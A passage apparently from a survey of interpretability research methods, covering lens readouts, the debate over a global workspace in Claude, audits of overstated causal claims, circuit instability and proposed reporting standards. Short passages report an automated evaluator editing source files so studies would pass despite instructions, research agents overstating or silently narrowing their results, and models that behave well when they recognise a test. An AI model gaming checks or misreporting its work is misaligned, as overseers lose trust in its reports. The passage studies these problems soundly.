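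Their paper also shows how the lens can mislead. In Ouro, a lens aimed at the final layer showed only punctuation in most loops, while lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed meaningful concepts. Two findings based on the top eight words disappeared when Wang and Reid used a more careful inventory of concepts. Removing one direction appeared to have no effect, but they found an effect when they removed ten. A researcher who tried only one version of the lens could therefore have reported a false positive or a false negative.

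Other studies had to adapt the method too. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended it to models that process images, and found similar functions across several model families despite differences in internal organisation. For image activations, they first had to subtract an average over other images, because otherwise the same uninformative words ranked highest for every image. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that the public lens for Gemma came from the base model, so it fitted a new one to the version trained to follow instructions. It also subtracted the rate at which unrelated control concepts appeared, a precaution that any claim based on lens readouts needs. *U-Space* (2026) reports that performance varied substantially with the layer, but it used a layer fixed in advance at two thirds of the depth.

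There is also a mathematical reason to expect the lens to work, at least approximately. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the averaged Jacobian to the best linear prediction of the model's output, and describes how the two diverge when activations aren't normally distributed or the network is strongly nonlinear. This connection and the experiments on several model families make it unlikely that the readouts are an artifact of Claude or of Anthropic's software.

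### Whether the contents form a workspace

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long divide the workspace claim into three versions of increasing strength:

- **Privileged set:** some representations are available for report, reasoning and control.
- **Privileged stream:** those representations also form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms that govern what enters and what happens next.
- **Full workspace:** the stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them, as the theory describes.

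Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for a privileged set and suggestive evidence for a stream. They note that the lens is likely to pick out vectors with large effects, so the vectors' influence doesn't show that they work together. Gurnee and colleagues had identified attention heads that relay J-space content between tokens, and disabling the top 1% cut reports of an injected concept from 54% to 9%. Butlin and colleagues reply that the scores used to find these heads are averages, so each head might carry only fragments of the J-space. They want to see heads that relay it more completely, and an account of how information enters it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their paper does not show separate modules.

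The lens also covers only concepts that have a single-token name. The model's real workspace, if it has one, might have a single representation for "sheepdog" and none for the exclamation mark, so measurements of the J-space could misstate the workspace's capacity and contents.

Dehaene and Naccache accept more of the analogy. They see parallels with the human workspace in reportability, limited capacity, broad connections, flexible use and the separation of deliberate from automatic processing. Their main doubts concern three features of the brain's workspace:

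- **Ignition:** in people, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either triggers a sudden, widespread response or fades away. At Dehaene and Naccache's prompting, Anthropic blended the input vectors of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while later layers settled on one country. But the activations as a whole did this as well as the J-space, so the effect is not specific to the proposed workspace.
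- **Capacity:** about 25 active vectors seemed too many, since human working memory holds three or four items. When Sonnet read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and one or two at any single layer.
- **Recurrence:** loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, whereas a standard transformer passes information through its layers once per token. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that depth and the rereading of earlier output might partly replace such loops.

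They also ask for tests used with human patients. In one, a person has to notice a break in a pattern that spans a whole sequence of sounds, which seems to require consciousness, unlike noticing a change from one sound to the next. They also want to know whether the J-space represents the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge. Anthropic has tried a version of another test they suggested, in which the model must avoid naming a concept that a passage implies. Removing the concept's vector from early workspace layers made the model fail at this about five times as often, but hardly affected its ability to name the concept.

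He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, propose a stricter test of whether part of a network uses a message or only passes on an answer. In their example, one module stores who has the football and another stores where each person is. In the original input, Jeff has the ball and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The experimenter replaces the first module's message with one from an input where Bill has the ball and is in the kitchen. The network will then give the ball's location as "room" if the new message has no effect, "kitchen" if it copies an answer contained in the message, and "hospital" if it combines the message with the second module's information. In small language models with a built-in workspace, 97% of answers were of the "hospital" type. A similar test of the J-space could show whether Qwen's middle steps feed into further reasoning or only carry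 the answer.

### What follows about consciousness

Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, report and control, from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues claim to have found functions associated with access consciousness and take no position on subjective experience.

Dehaene and Naccache hold that information needs only to enter a global workspace to become conscious. On that view, evidence of a workspace in Claude is direct evidence of some degree of consciousness, though they urge caution because Claude has no body, no lasting memory of events and little self-driven activity. Butlin and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that this kind of research has found in language models, but they raise their estimate of phenomenal consciousness only modestly.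 Scientists developed workspace theory by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people, which cannot show whether consciousness also requires something every living person has, such as a biological brain. Nanda writes that the paper barely changed his views on the question.

These positions differ on what a workspace would imply, not on whether one exists, so replication cannot decide between them. If the workspace finding holds in Qwen, the same arguments for and against consciousness will apply to Qwen.

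In one of Anthropic's experiments, removing J-space content made Claude models describe their own stream of consciousness in flatter, more mechanical language, while control disturbances of the same size had little effect. The same thing happened when the models described the feelings of a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, whether the text describes the model or a person.

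## What audits of published studies found and what standards have been proposed

Few interpretability papers get the outside scrutiny that Anthropic arranged for its workspace claim. Several groups have audited other papers in bulk, either by comparing the wording of claims with the evidence for them or by rerunning the analyses.

### Claims that go further than their evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sorted claims with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who arranges questions about cause and effect on a ladder with three rungs. They illustrate it with a model's refusal of harmful requests:

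| Rung | Question | What an answer supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| 2. Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal in the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism |
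| 3. Counterfactual | The model complied with one harmful prompt. What change would have made it refuse? | On this run, that change would have caused a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. They gave each claim one number for the rung its method can reach and another for the rung its wording implies:

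gap = max(0, claim rung − method rung)

A probe, for example, reaches rung 1. If a paper says its probe shows that the model "encodes" deception, the coding rules put that wording on rung 3, so the gap is two rungs. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, 76 of one rung and 23 of two. The rate was the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

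In 12 of the 99 cases, the gap depended only on a conventional verb or on the word "the" in phrases such as "the circuit". Without those, the rate falls to 47%, so Joshi and colleagues give a range of 47% to 54%. This range is too narrow because it ignores disagreement between the coders, which were language models. Claude Opus 4.5 did the first coding with human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated it with fixed instructions. Their rates ranged from 34% to 66%, and Opus 4.5's own rate fell to 41.9%. All seven agreed on the rung of a claim's wording only 34% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha for this judgement, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56. Joshi and colleagues had set a target of 0.6 beforehand. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections for 16% of them, mostly about where in the paper the claim appeared.

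The result also depends on how a few common verbs are read. The coding rules treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but a checklist for authors in the same paper lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. On the checklist's reading, a probe result worded this way has no gap. The coders also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The audit is good evidence that interpretability papers often use verbs that a reader could take too strongly, but much weaker evidence that half of their claims are exaggerated. Joshi and colleagues say explicitly that the rate should not be used to call the findings untrustworthy.

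It would be more useful to know whether strongly worded claims replicate less often. Joshi and colleagues' coding scheme included a replication score (0 if others had confirmed the finding, 0.5 if they had partly confirmed it and 1 if it had failed to replicate), but they published no totals. They describe one unnamed paper whose wording was up to two rungs too strong, although several groups had confirmed its results. Strong wording is therefore a reason to read the methods section closely, but nobody has shown that it predicts a failure to replicate.

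The third rung may also be easier to reach in a neural network than in medicine. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient at the same moment, but a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt and change one activation the second time. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that researchers can compute a component's effect exactly for a fixed input and a fixed replacement. Claims about internal states are harder to establish. To say that a model would have refused if it had not believed it was being tested, a researcher has to know which activations make up that belief and what to hold constant while changing them.

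### Evidence that fits several answers

A study can reach the right rung and still leave the answer open. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence, together with stated assumptions, rules out every value but one. Suppose a layer's activations predict refusal perfectly. The layer may cause the refusals, or an earlier layer may represent something else that affects both. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is true. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Jayabahu's secret-bit game needed conversations with rivals for the same reason.

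Interventions don't guarantee identification either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) takes its main example from earlier work by Makelov and colleagues. Changing a model's activations along the direction thought to represent a feature had the expected effect on behaviour, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. A researcher who had tried only the first direction would have concluded that it was the one the model uses.

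Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers for a section stating the assumptions under which a causal claim follows from the evidence. None had one, although six discussed some assumptions. Five of the ten treated a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as if it established the cause. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them. Even if the sample had been random, finding none in ten would be compatible with up to 26% of such papers having the section.

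A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but this is weak evidence because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, not the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of only 0.26. Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a validation score for an assumption, depending on how the disagreements were settled. Lin and Liu express moderate confidence in the pattern but don't offer it as an estimate for the whole field.

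### Circuits that change with the data

Méloux and colleagues tested results instead of wording. They studied circuits, which are small sets of connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. A typical search for a circuit works like this:

1. Run the model on a prompt, then replace the signal on one connection with its value from an altered prompt, and record how much the output changes.
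2. Do this for every connection and average the changes over many prompts.
3. Keep the connections with the largest averages.

The first step is slow in a large model, so most researchers use an approximation based on gradients. Méloux and colleagues tested a standard family of these methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three simple tasks. One task is to complete a sentence with a later year than the one already mentioned. They drew 100 new datasets at random from each original dataset, allowing repeats, and searched for the circuit again in each. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either.

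The index averaged 0.56 across models and tasks, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The average was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, or about 88% shared. These averages aren't strictly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts of one task.

The choice of method mattered much more. On the task with years, two versions of the search in the instruction-tuned Llama model gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections with an index of 0.086, meaning they shared only three connections. The difference in size exaggerates the disagreement a little, since the index could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36. But both circuits reproduced the full model's answers about 80% of the time, so anyone judging by that score would have accepted either one as the explanation. On another task, two circuits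 shared a single connection, but this is less worrying because neither was a good explanation of the model. One disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs and the other on up to 82%.

Méloux and colleagues trace the instability to the individual scores. Even when they computed each connection's effect exactly, its standard deviation across prompts was typically about half its mean, and the approximation often raised this above the mean. A standard deviation of half the mean doesn't make the average unreliable, though, because over 100 prompts it gives a standard error of only 5% of the mean. Much of the instability probably comes from connections close to the cut-off, which a small change in the average can move in or out of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues accept that a few borderline connections could explain part of the pattern. They also note that a circuit may have a stable core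 that their index would miss because it counts all connections equally.

They suggest reporting the average index over at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A researcher can do the same for a probe by refitting its direction on 100 resampled sets of prompts and reporting how similar the directions are. But a stable direction can still be mislabelled. For example, a direction that responds to the layout of multiple-choice questions would be extremely stable, even if a researcher had labelled it as an internal state.

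### Running the code

A reader can't tell from a paper whether its code does what the text describes. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator that reads a study's report, runs its code, tries to reproduce its results and tests them on new models or data. They applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research. People wrote ten of these, and AI research agents produced the other 20, of which ten tried to replicate published work and ten answered open questions.

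More than 90% of the 30 studies had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that did not follow from the results. Two thirds of the sample was the work of AI agents, so these are not failure rates for published papers. Many of the failures were minor, such as a missing software package or an error that the research agent fixed a few lines later.

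The counting method also raises the failure rates. The evaluator ran three times, and a study passed a check only if it passed in all three runs. If a study faced ten checks and each run wrongly failed a check 5% of the time, independently, then 79% of flawless studies would fail at least one check. However, human experts using the same checklist found 87 failures, and the evaluator found 67 of those, so most of the problems were real. The evaluator also reported 51 failures that the experts had missed. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each study had only one expert reviewer.

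One research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but the evaluator got 0.72. The results differed because the agent had used only the first 20 examples and had not said so. Another agent said its results "strongly" supported a known circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. One human-written repository lacked the code for a probe analysis described in the paper. When Bai and colleagues gave the evaluator only the written report, or let it read the code without running it, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45%.

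Early versions of the automated evaluator that Bai and colleagues used sometimes edited the source files so that a study would pass, despite instructions not to, and they had to restrict its access. But a careful human check took 2.2 hours on average, and over three hours for some human-written work, which is longer than most reviewers will spend running somebody else's code.

### What the proposed standards would require

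The proposals that followed these findings differ mainly in how much new work they require. The least demanding require only that authors be explicit. In the seven-item checklist from Joshi and colleagues, authors state the exact quantity they measured, the rung their method reaches and the rung their claim needs, and check that the method's rung is at least as high as the claim's. They also list the alternatives they have not ruled out, the choices they varied, and the models and tasks to which the claim applies. An author whose evidence falls short can run another experiment or weaken the claim.

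Lin and Liu propose that every paper making a causal claim include a numbered list of assumptions. Each assumption would need a test, an estimate of how the conclusion changes if it fails, or a description of what would count against it. They acknowledge that such sections could turn into boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers learn to distinguish real assumptions from perfunctory ones.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the demand is for better evidence, not just better disclosure. A claim about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and each property serves a purpose:

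- A developer who wants to repair a fault needs a claim that an experiment could prove wrong. Otherwise there is no way to tell whether the repair addressed the cause.
- A developer who wants to find hidden faults needs an interpretation that stays the same on new kinds of input.
- A developer who wants to foresee faults needs a claim that predicts which inputs will cause trouble.

In the second point, "reproducible" has a stronger meaning than it does for Bai and colleagues. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. One neuron makes the model choose masculine words. It could represent "doctor", which would make the model biased, or "male", which would not. Rerunning the code would give the same result every time, but only text about female doctors, or about men with other jobs, could show which concept the neuron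 represents.

Another proposal deals with choices in the analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) would have authors list every option that a competent analyst could defend, run all the combinations, and use published code to turn each result into a claim. They would then report the share of combinations that support the most common claim:

π* = (combinations that support the most common claim) / (all combinations)

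A claim would pass at a tolerance of 10% if π* were at least 0.9. In Noël's study of prompt wording, 21 of the 36 pairs of framings gave scores that rose with model size for the Qwen2.5 models, so π* for the claim "awareness rises with size" would be 0.58. For OLMo-2 it would be 0.83, so the claim would fail for both model families.

This rule doesn't require anyone to decide which analysis is correct, but authors can raise π* by listing fewer options or making a vaguer claim. For example, "Wording affects the score" would have had the maximum π*. A confounded measure could also pass easily, because every way of analysing the same unmatched prompts would share the confound.

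*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform for checking claims. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms too small for a paper, and would gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim relies on and warn everyone following the claim if one of them fails. The paper gives the example of a disagreement about how small networks learn a type of algebra. Two peer-reviewed papers reached opposite conclusions, and it took a third to show that both were partly right but had used methods that could not be compared.

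Lan and colleagues suggest that software could weigh the evidence and estimate how likely each claim is to be valid. The *Verdicts* page of the website Mechanistic Validity recommends named levels of support instead, because a score of 0.73 would suggest more precision than the evidence has and would hide the difference between one causal experiment and several independent kinds of evidence. The site's *Case Studies* give the highest level, "validated" within a stated scope, to the explanation of how a toy network does modular addition, where researchers have accounted for every weight matrix. Induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, get the next level down because many groups have confirmed them by different methods. Named levels seem better for claims about internal states, because a probability would require an estimate of how often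 such claims turn out to be true, and nobody has one.

Another rule from the same site, *Criterion M5*, is easy to apply and requires every score to appear next to at least one published baseline for the same task and model. For example, a sycophancy probe's AUROC of 0.85 is hard to interpret without knowing that a word-count baseline reaches 0.84.

### Criteria fixed in advance

Researchers pre-register a study by writing down its hypotheses, analysis and threshold for success before seeing the data. This prevents them from picking the best of many layers afterwards and presenting it as the one they had planned to test. It also makes a negative result more informative, since readers know what would have counted as a positive one.

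Some researchers already pre-register tests of activation measures. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) examines whether concepts from the physics of solids describe language models. Of four registered pilot studies, three contradicted their hypotheses and one gave a mixed result. The paper also describes related work in which a registered measure of how attention decays changed sign between model families of similar size. Without a registered prediction, a researcher could have published the result from the family with the expected sign and treated the other as an exception.

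*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of whether models compute the intermediate values in a calculation, labels every analysis by when its rules were set. Some were registered, some had a rule written down just before the run, and others were exploratory. In one registered analysis, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points, short of the 8.25 threshold, so the paper lists the result as unclear. The paper also reports that another registered analysis was unusable because its sanity check did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

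A registered threshold can be wrong. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether models represent future outcomes before they choose, a probe had to make a correct prediction for both members of a pair of prompts. The original plan put the chance level at 0.25, which is right for two independent guesses with two options each. But if the correct answers within a pair are opposites, an uninformative probe that always gives opposite answers will get both right half the time, so the chance level is 0.5. The researchers discovered this by simulating uninformative probes before they had any real data, and they changed the test. A laboratory that discovered the problem only after a probe scored 0.45, which is above the planned chance level but below the correct one, would have found the result much harder to give up.

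A negative result also requires evidence that the experimental change took effect. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a registered test of transcription software, includes a separate check that the change reached the system. The failed attempt to make Llama-3.1-405B report injected concepts had a similar check, since the vectors changed what the model wrote about.

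Registration offers less protection for open-weight models than it does in medicine. A drug company can't know the result of a trial before patients have taken the drug, but anyone can download Pythia, run an experiment and register the plan afterwards. Readers have to trust that this did not happen, unless a second group runs the analysis or the plan names an unreleased model. Registration also doesn't fix a badly chosen comparison, such as one between prompts of different lengths.

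### Which practices researchers already use

Most of these standards are still only proposals, including the checklist from Joshi and colleagues, the assumptions section from Lin and Liu, the minimum index of 0.8 and the rule based on π*. Nobody has yet built the platform that Lan and colleagues describe, and they say it would depend on active users whom they have not recruited. Bai and colleagues have built their evaluator but have tested it on only 30 studies. *Explanation Multiplicity* rests on one model and one task, and a registered replication on a second model is still to come.

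NeurIPS already requires authors to complete a checklist, which *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reproduces. In the first item, authors state whether the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. Under the guidelines, claims should match the results and reflect how far these can be expected to generalise. This covers much of the new proposals, but authors assess their own papers and are warned in the guidelines that reviewers will not look kindly on a "no".

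Other practices are optional. Many researchers release their code, some register their criteria, and a few compare trained networks with randomised ones or test dozens of prompt framings. Researchers also criticise and repeat each other's work on forums such as LessWrong. Lan and colleagues value these discussions but worry that they are scattered and easily lost.

### The case for judging a measure by its usefulness

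Some researchers doubt that claims about internal states need such elaborate standards. In 2025, Nanda, who reviewed the workspace paper, and others argued for what they call pragmatic interpretability. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, researchers should choose test tasks where success would mean progress towards a real goal, and judge their methods by performance on those tasks. On this view, researchers can trust a measure when it outperforms simple baselines on a useful task.

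Testing a measure on a useful task provides an outside check that doesn't depend on how well someone argues for the measure. Interpretability scores for sparse autoencoders looked impressive until someone computed them on random networks, whereas a cyberattack detector that catches no attacks fails immediately. A company can also use a probe for misuse without deciding whether it detects intention or vocabulary. Testing on useful tasks may also encourage more careful language. In the audit by Joshi and colleagues, an average of 35% of claims in papers on applied systems had a gap between claim and evidence, compared with 64% in papers on circuits. The audit included only seven applied papers, but Joshi and colleagues name one of them, the study of Gemini's probes by Kramár and colleagues, as a model of claims that match their evidence.

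Strict rules also discourage exploration. Most hypotheses worth registering come from trying many things without a plan, and researchers who must justify every assumption first will try fewer. A field can tolerate many false leads if follow-up tests are quick and inexpensive. Rules written early may also entrench the wrong standards. A requirement to beat a random network would have counted against the probes for parts of speech in ELMo's second layer, which barely beat one but seem to have used different information from the probes on the random network.

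Defenders of standards accept part of this. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to be few, justified by evidence and easy to remove, and Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist should not discourage exploration. But they disagree with the pragmatic view about what a success shows. Joshi and colleagues argue that doing well on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would also do well on that task but fail on the real one. They point to edits of a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question, and to probes based on sparse autoencoders that fail on new kinds of data. Researchers can't tell from a benchmark score which changes in the data will break a measure. Lan and colleagues add that "it works" always depends on a definition of working, and that a benchmark may leave out the cases that matter.

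A pragmatist can argue that more testing will find a measure's limits without any theory. For example, Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on long inputs and found that the probes failed. Proofs of identifiability depend on assumptions about the data that may be as hard to verify as the original claim, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that whether those assumptions hold in practice is an open question.

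Which side is right seems to depend on whether a developer can collect examples of the situations that matter. Usefulness is a good enough standard for a misuse monitor, because the developer can label a sample of real attacks, measure how many the probe missed and retrain it. A deception detector is supposed to work in situations nobody has observed, perhaps with a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The developer can measure success only on substitutes such as role-play or planted goals, and a high score on those is not enough to show that the detector works.

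### The standards applied to the participation ratio

The invented laboratory claimed, from 20 prompts of each kind, that self-reflection lowers the average participation ratio from 28 to 24. Combined, the standards would put these questions to it:

| Question | Evidence needed | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code give 28 and 24? | Someone else runs it | The paper doesn't describe what the laboratory did |
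| Is there a difference? | New, varied prompts, with the layer and threshold registered; about 175 per group if the true d is 0.3 | Chance, or an effect too small to matter |
| Does it survive other reasonable analyses? | Different token selections and estimators of dimension mostly agree | The result reflects one analyst's choices |
| Is it about self-reflection? | Matched prompts, responses of equal length, randomised copies of the model | The ratio tracks length, topic or wording |
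| Does the model use it? | Changing the spread of the activations alters self-reflection more than a control disturbance does | The fall is a by-product, though it could still serve as a signal |
| Is it useful? | It detects reflective responses better than length or word counts do | There is no practical reason to compute it |
| Does it hold elsewhere? | Predictions for other models, written down beforehand | The claim covers one model only |

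The laboratory can make a slightly stronger claim than it might appear, because it chose the prompts and so intervened on the model's input. If the difference is not due to chance, the laboratory can say that switching from one set of prompts to the other lowers the ratio. It cannot say which feature of the prompts is responsible, or that the ratio affects anything the model does.

The order of the rows affects how much work is needed. Rerunning the code and analysing randomised copies of the model could take an afternoon, and either check could settle the question before anyone writes 350 new prompts. The intervention is the most difficult row, and a laboratory can skip it unless it wants to explain how models reflect on themselves rather than only build a detector.

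The laboratory could also satisfy Joshi and colleagues without more experiments by narrowing its claim. It could write that, in one model and at one layer, the ratio was lower for one set of 20 prompts than for another, with a d between about 0.16 and 1.44, and that it had not ruled out differences in length or topic as the cause. This would be accurate, but the laboratory would no longer be claiming to have detected an internal state.
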